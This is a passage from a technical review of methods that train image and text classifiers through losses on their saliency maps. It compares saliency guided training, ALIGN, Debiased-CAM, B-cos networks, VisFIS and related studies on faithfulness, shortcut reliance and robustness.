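Ismail and colleagues replaced half of the pixels in each image, with λ = 1. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on photographs of 260 bird species. In their example maps, the saliency fell mostly on the object instead of the background.

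Ismail and colleagues ran a deletion test only on MNIST, where they could replace removed pixels with the black of the background. Accuracy fell faster after saliency guided training with every gradient method they tried. With plain gradients, the area under the accuracy curve dropped from 3,360 to 1,818. Using the average pixel value instead of black, or using ROAR, gave different results, so they distrust removal tests on images where the value of an uninformative pixel is unknown. For CIFAR-10 and the birds, the evidence is therefore how the maps look and the spread of the gradients, neither of which measures faithfulness.

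The method also doubles the memory needed for each batch. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24, and total training time rose from about 47 minutes to two and a half hours.

### ALIGN: learning the mask as well

ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action*, trains a second, much smaller network to draw the masks. This masker gives each pixel a value M between 0 and 1. It learns from the image's label and from the classifier's predictions on two altered copies, one with the marked region kept and one with it removed:

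d = f_y(x × M) − f_y(x × (1 − M))

masker loss = (d − 1)² + λ₁ Σ M + λ₂ × roughness of M

f_y is the probability of the true class. If it is 0.9 for the marked region alone and 0.2 for the rest of the image, d is 0.7 and the first term is 0.09. The other terms keep the mask small and smooth.

The program updates the masker with the classifier fixed, then the classifier with the masker fixed, and repeats. The classifier's loss is

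cross-entropy + λ₃ × (pixel-by-pixel cross-entropy between its Grad-CAM map and M) + λ₄ × regularisation

The regularisation blends two images from the same class and penalises the classifier if its map of the blend differs from the blend of its maps of the two images. The classifier first trains without the masker, so that the masker doesn't start from arbitrary predictions.

The main claim for ALIGN is that it helps a classifier cope with new kinds of images. The test uses VLCS, a set of four photograph collections with the same five classes. The classifier trains on one collection and faces the other three without retraining. These are the average accuracies on those three:

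| Trained on | Labels only | Saliency guided training | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| LabelMe | 71.2% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| Caltech101 | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.6% |
| SUN09 | 65.9% | 66.1% | 63.0% |

ALIGN had the best accuracy of five methods in 8 of the 12 pairings, but did worse than training on labels alone in the other 4. The average accuracy over all 12 rose from 64.6% to 65.9%. The results table doesn't show the variation between runs, so it is hard to say how much of this small gain is real.

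One of the paper's control experiments replaced the learned mask with the brightness of each pixel, which has no particular connection with the object. On ordinary VOC2007 test images, accuracy was 86.91% with the learned mask, 86.90% with brightness and 85.61% with no map loss, so the gain there evidently didn't depend on marking the right pixels. The learned mask did matter at one location in Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, where accuracy was 83.6% with the mask, 78.0% with brightness and 77.4% with no map loss.

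### Debiased-CAM: recovering the map of a clean image

Maps can also go astray when the image is blurred, discoloured or dark. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, show a photograph of a man with a fish. On the sharp version, the Grad-CAM map for "fish" marks the fish, but on a blurred version it marks the man. Retraining on blurred images improved predictions without bringing the maps back to the fish, so they trained the maps too:

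1. Train a network on clean images and save its Grad-CAM maps.
2. Make blurred or recoloured copies of the images.
3. Train a second network on the copies, with a loss that adds the mean squared difference between its map of each copy and the saved map of the original.

One version also learns to estimate how strong the distortion is, so that it can handle images with an unknown amount of blur.

On blurred photographs from wearable cameras, Debiased-CAM raised the maps' correlation with the clean maps by up to 229%, while ordinary retraining raised it by less than 44%. Predictions also improved. In a user study, 32 people marked the parts of each sharp photograph that mattered for its label. For blurred images, the Debiased-CAM maps reached 69% to 79% of the clean maps' agreement with these marks, compared with 21% to 44% for the uncorrected maps.

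Zhang and colleagues call the correlation with the clean map "faithfulness", but it does not measure whether a map shows what the network used. They accept that the map of a blurred image represents which parts of that image the network relies on. If the first network used the man to classify the blurred photograph, a map that marks him is faithful, even if it differs from the clean map.

The retrained network may have learned to use the fish, or it may only have learned to produce the expected map. The better predictions make the first explanation more likely, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Covering the fish in the blurred image would test this more directly. The method also assumes that the clean maps are correct. If the first network relies on a shortcut in clean images, its maps will mark the shortcut, and the second network will learn to mark it too.

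### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, redesign the neuron so that the network's own calculation yields the map. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results. The sum equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos neuron scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and raises the cosine to a power B, usually 2:

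output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B × (sign of the cosine)

The output is large only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training makes the weights resemble the patterns they detect. The output is also a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ.

For the input (3, 4) with B = 2, a ŵ of (0.6, 0.8) gives a cosine of 1 and an output of 5, with 1.8 from the first component and 3.2 from the second. If ŵ is (1, 0) instead, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, all from the first component.

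Each layer is a weighted sum of this kind, so for any one image the whole network reduces to a single matrix:

f(x) = W(x) x

The map shows how much each pixel contributes to this sum, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. This requires a network without bias terms, which are constants added to a neuron's output.

An exact sum still doesn't predict how the output will change when the image changes, because W(x) changes too. With ŵ = (1, 0), the second input gets a score of zero, but lowering it from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The impossibility theorems place the same limit on complete methods.

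*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) tests the maps on grids of nine images from different classes. The score is the share of a class's positive saliency that falls on that class's image. A B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2% with its own maps and 57.5% with integrated gradients. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.9% with integrated gradients.

How much accuracy B-cos networks lose depends on the architecture. On ImageNet, the B-cos ResNet-50 lost only 0.2 percentage points, but ConvNext-Tiny lost 5.0 and the smallest vision transformer lost 10.3. The original version of B-cos also made training and prediction up to 60% slower.

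Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, reduce the cost by converting networks that are already trained. They set B to 2, remove the bias terms and fine-tune. These are the ImageNet accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Smallest transformer (ViT-Ti) | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
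| Larger transformer (ViT-B) | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Some converted networks were more accurate than the originals, perhaps because they had more training. The accuracy of a stronger ResNet-50, which had already trained for longer, fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. On average, conversion took about a fifth of the training time to match the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch.

### The circularity objection

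Saliency guided training teaches a network to ignore changes to low-ranked pixels, and masking tests measure how the network responds to such changes. The network may therefore score well because it was trained on the kind of change the tests use.

For ALIGN, the overlap is exact. Its evaluation uses comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability when the marked region is removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only that region remains. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Subtracting one from the other gives

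[f_y(x) − f_y(rest)] − [f_y(x) − f_y(marked region)] = f_y(marked region) − f_y(rest)

The right-hand side is d, which the masker is trained to maximise. But the tests score the classifier's Grad-CAM map, so the advantage can affect the scores only through the map loss.

Training with masks does not always improve comprehensiveness over training on labels alone. In ALIGN's experiments on eight image collections, ALIGN improved it in seven, but saliency guided training did so in only three. Those tests may disadvantage saliency guided training, because it works on input gradients instead of Grad-CAM.

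Masking scores are also a poor way to compare two networks. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that language models with the same design and similar accuracy can have very different scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised a text classifier's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 by adding a program that recognised masked reviews and altered the output. The classifier's predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews did not change. Retraining an image classifier may likewise improve its score by changing how it handles masked images, without improving the map.

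Training a network on some masked images can make the test fairer, though, because the masked test images then resemble its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) hides random words in half of each training batch and reports no loss of performance on complete text. Random masks don't depend on any map, so they give no saliency method an advantage. Ismail and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones, but networks trained with the same amount of random masking would have been a better comparison.

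Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use this idea to compare image classifiers. They fine-tune every network on images, blanking out one random patch in half of them. They then blank out each patch of a test image in turn and compute the rank correlation between the drops in the class score and the map's totals for the patches. A rank correlation doesn't depend on how confident the network is, which makes different networks easier to compare. B-cos networks did better than standard ones, and extra training on blanked-out patches can't explain this because every network had it. They also found that networks with more faithful maps tended to be less accurate.

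A fair test of the map still doesn't check whether the model relies on good evidence. In the two-feature classifier from the RRR example, the true feature has a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 3. If both inputs are 1, saliency guided training that masks one feature will mask the true one, because its gradient is smaller. Setting it to 0 lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.953, for a divergence of 0.012. Weights of 0 and 4 would give the same prediction for this input and no divergence. Penalizing this divergence therefore favors dropping the true feature. The classifier's map would then be perfectly faithful but mark only the shortcut. On real data, the cross-entropy term would counter this change wherever the true feature helps classify images for which the shortcut is misleading.

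ALIGN has the same weakness, since a mask that keeps only a hospital tag does well on the masker's loss if the tag is enough for the classifier's prediction. Böhle and colleagues found neurons in a B-cos network that responded mainly to watermarks. In later B-cos networks, the maps showed that the edges of the image contributed heavily to every class. The networks were using the edges to raise all the class scores and the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps were right, and the developers had to change the training targets to make the networks use the object as positive evidence.

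## Whether a better map means a better model

Training with an explanation loss can change a classifier's saliency maps without changing what the classifier relies on, although developers who use this training assume the two change together. Any change to the weights that brings the map closer to the mask lowers the loss, and a map can change a great deal while the predictions barely change.

For the loss to correct the classifier, the map has to stay faithful while training pushes it towards a particular shape. The mask also has to cover the real evidence and leave out the shortcut. Otherwise, the map can improve while the classifier keeps using the shortcut. To detect this, researchers need measurements that don't depend on the trained map, such as accuracy on a shifted test set or predictions on images that contain only the shortcut.

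Text classifiers have the same problem. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examines classifiers trained so that their maps match words people had marked. When the map came only from the top layer's attention weights, training could make it match the marked words, but there was little evidence that the classifier relied on those words more. Training worked better with maps that follow information through the whole model, but the classifiers then made worse predictions.

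### X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Viviano and colleagues set out to show that saliency maps and performance improve together. They created two tasks in which an irrelevant feature was correlated with the disease in the training images and with its absence in the test images.

The first task was to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two imaging centres. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre, and in the test set 90% came from the other. Classifiers in such studies often use the patient's shoulders to identify the centre, so the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. The second task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the view (whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front), and the masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

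Besides ActDiff, GradMask and RRR, the team tried two other methods. One trains the network only on copies of the images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The other, called adversarial training here, adds a second network that tries to tell from the classifier's internal features whether an image was masked, and the classifier learns to prevent this. To compute the IoU, the team kept as many of the highest-scoring pixels in each map as the mask contained. The table gives averages over ten runs, with IoU for input gradients:

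| Training | Centre: AUC | Centre: IoU | View: AUC | View: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask and ActDiff improved both the AUC and the maps on the first task. But training on masked images gave the highest AUC with slightly worse maps, which marked the shoulders even more than before. On the second task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the IoU fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The fall is small, but integrated gradients and occlusion maps got worse too. (One passage in the paper describes the change as a minor increase, which its own results contradict.)

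GradMask had the best maps on the second task, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means it was relying on the view, which now predicted the wrong label. A network that ignored both the view and the disease would score 0.5, so GradMask may have weakened the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues suggest a reason why maps can mark the wrong region after a successful correction. A filter that learns a pattern inside the mask will also respond to similar patterns outside it. A network trained on masked images has not learned to associate shoulders with disease, so its response to a shoulder may do little to favour one diagnosis over the other, but the map still shows that response.

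Some of the methods made the classifier worse when there was no shortcut to correct. The team repeated the experiments with disease spread equally over both centres or both views. On pneumonia, the AUC was 0.76 for the ordinary network trained only on labels, 0.65 with adversarial training, 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with masked images. ActDiff also lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63, although its results varied widely between runs. GradMask and RRR stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary network on both tasks. The methods that worked best against the view shortcut were therefore the riskiest to use before confirming that a shortcut exists.

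Viviano and colleagues doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation, but they caution that their samples were small, the shifts were large, and all the real images were medical. None of the methods can remove a shortcut that lies inside the mask. This limitation probably matters a great deal here, because the two views differ across the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. On their artificial images of crosses, where the shortcut was a small box outside the mask, AUC and IoU did rise together.

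The pneumonia maps were also poor even without the shortcut. The ordinary network's IoU was only 0.17, so IoU could hardly separate good networks from bad ones. The gains in AUC are probably overstated, because the shortcut was already reversed in the validation images, as it was for the crosses.

### Gains that don't depend on the right regions

A retrained model can also have better maps and better predictions without one causing the other. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) demonstrated this with visual question answering, in which a model chooses an answer to a question about an image. Such models often guess from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The test set, VQA-CPv2, exposes this guessing by changing which answers are common.

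They studied HINT and a related method called SCR, which penalises a model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Both methods learn from importance scores based on what people marked or wrote. The team replaced these scores with inverted ones, which made the irrelevant regions count as relevant, and with random numbers:

| Scores used in training | HINT | SCR |
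|---|---|---|
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model without either method scored 40.1%, so all eight versions gained about the same amount. The differences between the kinds of score were not statistically significant.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning the added loss stopped the model from fitting the training answers so closely. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. To test this, they dropped the maps and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, this loss raised test accuracy to 48.9%. On a dataset where the common answers stayed the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

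The human scores did improve the maps. With random or inverted scores, the region that most influenced a correct answer was more often outside the three most relevant regions. But even with human scores, this was true of 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. A researcher who saw only the better maps and the higher accuracy would naturally have credited the accuracy to the maps.

Tests of a map loss should therefore include a control with wrong masks. Friedrich and colleagues included this control in their comparison and found that CDEP gained almost as much from useless masks as from correct ones.

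In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that earlier tests gave these methods little chance to work. The models they studied take a list of detected objects as input rather than pixels, and the detector often misses or misidentifies the relevant object. Only 30% of the training questions had all the relevant objects in the input. If a question is about a cow that the detector has labelled as something else, the loss trains the model to rely on a wrong description. Matching objects to human annotations by position alone also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content.

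Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and tested the models on shifted questions whose relevant objects were all in the input. Adding the information raised accuracy from 55.9% to 62.5% without any map loss. VisFIS, a method that combines four objectives, raised accuracy by 1.7 points without the added information and by 6.3 points with it. The 6.3-point gain shrank to 3.9 when objects were matched by position alone, so the accuracy of the annotations mattered. Repairing the input required unusually complete annotations, but the study shows that failures on a bad input can be weak evidence about the loss itself.

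### Plausible maps and correct predictions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, designed the method with the random-cue result in mind. Its four objectives use the same human annotations in different ways. In the formulas, f is the model's output, x_e is the input with only the relevant regions left, and x_u is the input with only the irrelevant ones:

| Objective | Loss | Aim |
|---|---|---|
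| Sufficiency | cross-entropy between f(x_e) and the true answer | A correct answer from the relevant regions alone |
| Uncertainty | D_KL(equal probabilities ‖ f(x_u)) | No confident answer from the rest |
| Invariance | sum of absolute map scores on the irrelevant regions | Little saliency outside the mask |
| Alignment | 1 − cosine similarity of map and mask | A map that resembles the mask |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the model's training inputs without computing a map, while invariance and alignment act on the map. Cosine similarity depends on the pattern of the scores, not their overall size, so the maps (3, 1) and (6, 2) both have a similarity of 0.95 to the mask (1, 0).

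On CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-drawn scenes and exact outlines of the relevant objects, VisFIS raised accuracy on shifted questions from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random annotations it lowered accuracy to 33.3%, so the gain depended on marking the right regions. Of the objectives used alone, alignment, which is a map loss, added the most at 4.8 points, followed by sufficiency at 4.1, invariance at 2.1 and uncertainty at 1.5.

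The most accurate models did not have the most plausible maps. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the map and the human scores. It was 0.29 for the baseline, which had no guidance, 0.37 with alignment alone and 0.23 with all four objectives. The model trained with all four did best on shifted questions, but its maps were less plausible than the baseline's. Across all their models, the correlation between accuracy and average plausibility was 0.14 ± 0.19, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

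Grouping 4 million individual predictions by how faithful their maps were in masking tests revealed a clearer pattern. Among the most faithful maps, the estimated chance of a correct prediction rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to whether the prediction was correct.

This makes sense because only a faithful map can indicate that the model used the wrong object. Ying and colleagues caution that the link between odd maps and wrong answers may not be causal. Hard questions, for example, could lead to both. The result also depends on masks that contain the right evidence. CLEVR-XAI can guarantee this because a program generates both the scenes and the questions.

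The team then asked whether a developer without a shifted test set could predict a model's accuracy on one. They measured each model's accuracy on the relevant regions alone, its confidence on the irrelevant ones and the stability of its answers when irrelevant regions changed. These measures had correlations of 0.33, 0.02 and 0.16 with accuracy on the shifted test set. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, and adding the three measures to it did not improve the prediction. Adding measures of plausibility and faithfulness did not help either.

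The test changed how often each answer occurred, so the measures might be more useful when the shortcut is visual. But they did no better than ordinary accuracy, so they can't replace testing on images where the shortcut fails.

### Four outcomes for the same networks

Dembinsky and colleagues applied the VisFIS objectives to image classification and measured accuracy, reliance, plausibility and faithfulness on the same networks. In their images of clothing on photographic backgrounds, the shortcut (a coloured square, a type of background or a tint) matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test set it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

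They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. For each objective they tried five strengths, with five runs at each. The losses on the map used input gradients. To measure reliance, they tested each network on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut, and computed

preference for clothing = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

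A network that scores 60% on the clothing and 90% on the square has a preference of −30 points. Training can raise this number by improving accuracy on the clothing or by lowering accuracy on the square, so the team also looked at each accuracy separately.

These are the main results, which come mostly from the ResNet:

| Outcome | Sufficiency (clothing-only copies) | Invariance and alignment (losses on the map) |
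|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the shifted test set | Average gains of up to 4.8 points | Average gains of at most 1.6 points |
| Preference for clothing | Clearest rise, for squares and strong background shortcuts | Smaller and less consistent changes |
| Share of saliency on the clothing | Modest gains | Average gains of up to 14 points |
| Faithfulness of the maps | Often lower | Higher in some settings, mainly for gradient maps |

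Sufficiency changed the networks' behaviour most because the square is missing from the clothing-only copies, so the networks cannot use it to lower the loss. The losses on the map had the largest effect on the maps. They only discourage a gradient at the square and leave the square in every training image, where it still predicts the label.

Uncertainty was the least reliable objective. It sometimes made the shortcut less useful to the network, but often made the clothing less useful too. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined, although they had in question answering. This may be because the team reused the best strength for each objective instead of tuning the four together.

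The transformer showed the same general pattern for accuracy and reliance, though it had less room to improve. In both networks, the gains on the shifted test set came mostly where the shortcut was strong. Some of these gains came with lower accuracy on images that still had the shortcut, as expected when a network stops using it.

### Why a tint is hard to correct

A tint covers the clothing as well as the background, so it remains in the clothing-only copies and still predicts the class.

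A loss on the map has the same problem. Suppose the training images of shirts have a red tint. A network could recognise shirts by measuring how red the clothing is and ignoring the background. All of its saliency would fall inside the mask, and the map would be faithful, but the network would be relying entirely on the tint.

In the experiments, the losses on the map competed better with sufficiency on tints than on the other shortcuts, but their gains were small and inconsistent. Training on copies of the images with randomly changed tints would directly target the link between tint and class, but someone would first have to notice the tint.

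### Why faithfulness can fall after a correction

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with those that the map ranked highest and once starting with the lowest. After each step they checked whether the network still predicted the same class. (For LIME and SHAP, they removed whole segments of the image.) The score is

Σ_i (L_i − M_i) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

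where n is the number of steps. L_i is 1 if the prediction survives step i when the lowest-ranked pixels go first, and M_i is 1 if it survives when the highest-ranked go first. Otherwise they are 0. The last factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.125 and 0.016. If removing the highest-ranked pixels changes the prediction immediately and removing the lowest-ranked ones changes it only at the fourth step, the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.125, or about 1.55. If the prediction changes at the same step in both orders, the score is zero.

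When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency improved shifted accuracy and increased the preference for clothing, but the score fell for all six kinds of map. Similarly, for the strongest square shortcut, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility but reduced faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the maps towards the clothing more than it moved the network's behaviour. The network still responded somewhat to the square, but the new maps no longer showed this.

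The score may also fall because the retrained network is harder to explain. When a network relies on one small square, a map that marks the square identifies the pixels whose removal changes the prediction. If retraining teaches the network to use the whole garment, removing a few pixels may have little effect, and even a good ranking of the pixels will get a lower score. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the new map is worse.

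Training on clothing-only copies could also distort the test, because the copies have the same plain filling that the test uses for removed pixels. But adding noise to the pixels instead of replacing them led to similar conclusions, so familiarity with the filling probably doesn't fully explain the results.

The results for the transformer were more favourable. Its maps scored lower at the start in several settings, and retraining raised their scores more often, especially for methods such as occlusion and LIME. However, no objective was consistently best, and neither the type nor the strength of the shortcut predicted whether the score would rise or fall.

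A high faithfulness score wouldn't prove that a correction had worked, since a map that marks the square is faithful if the network still relies on the square.

Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that artificial shortcuts simplify the problem, and that another training map might change the balance between the objectives. When they chose each objective's strength by plausibility instead of by accuracy on the shifted test set, plausibility improved more consistently, and invariance and alignment were still the best objectives for improving it. A published improvement in one outcome may therefore depend on which outcome the researchers used to choose the settings.

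### When training the map changes the model

Training losses on the saliency map have worked best against shortcuts that lie apart from the object, such as the squares in Decoy MNIST and the box in the images of crosses. Shortcuts that nobody has marked can still remain. Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches beside skin lesions, but a map of the RRR network then highlighted the dark corners of a photograph, a possible shortcut they had not known about.

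An experiment by Rao and colleagues gives unusually direct evidence that a map loss can change what a network relies on. Bird and background always match in the Waterbirds-100 training images, so the labels are the same whether the task is to name the bird or the background. The team trained B-cos networks for each task with the energy loss, using the area inside the box around the bird as the mask for the first task and the area outside it for the second.

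Test images of waterbirds on land show whether a network follows the bird or the background. Without guidance, the network followed the bird in 43.4% of these images and the background in the rest. It followed the bird in 56.1% when the bird was the mask and in 37.2% when the background was the mask. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so the difference of about 19 points must come mainly from the masks. A general regularising effect like the one Shrestha and colleagues found would not push the network in opposite directions.

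Larger models have benefited too. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned several vision transformers on 1,500 ImageNet images, three from each of 500 classes. Their loss pushes saliency on the background towards 0 and saliency on the object towards 1. The object term has a much smaller weight, so that the model can still concentrate on parts of the object. A third term increases the model's confidence in the class it already predicts.

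Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which varies the viewpoint and background. It rose less on drawings and other artwork, which often have no background to misuse, and fell slightly on ordinary ImageNet images. RRR and GradMask did worse on the two sets of difficult photographs when used for the same kind of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with masks was not enough by itself. Automatically generated masks worked as well as human ones and often better.

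Without the third term, the maps came to resemble the masks but accuracy fell sharply, so anyone who checked only the maps would have mistaken that version for a success.

A good mask can also come from physics. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the sheet's surface had moved. They fitted an established formula for the stress around a crack tip to each set of measurements, and used the resulting areas of high stress as the target for a version of Grad-CAM. One target marked every point above a stress threshold equally, and another was graded by the amount of stress. For comparison, they also trained networks towards two misleading targets in the corners of the image.

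They first trained each network on labels alone, then added the map loss. The table gives averages over ten networks for each target. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marked exactly one connected region as the crack tip, measured here on the data that differed most from the training data. The deletion score is lower for more faithful maps:

| Target | Segmentation loss | Reliability | Deletion score, before and after the map loss |
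|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| High stress, marked equally | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High stress, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two fading corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.55 |

The first stress target improved all three measures. The misleading targets made the maps less faithful, so the benefit depended on the target's content, not just on having one. But the misleading targets did not make the segmentation worse. Talies and colleagues think this is because steering the networks towards the corners also steered them away from the noisy measurements along the crack's path.

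The graded target shows the risk of relying on any one of these measures. It came from the same physics, matched the best segmentation loss and produced the most faithful maps, yet its networks were the least reliable on unfamiliar data. Their reliability also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The reliability measure is crude, since a single region in the wrong place counts as a success. The team chose the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, so the losses in the table show the best that each target achieved.

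With a formula, people don't have to draw masks, and there is better reason to trust the target than if it came from an annotator's impression. However, Talies and colleagues concede that suitable tasks for their method are hard to find, partly because few fields can provide such a target without manual annotation.
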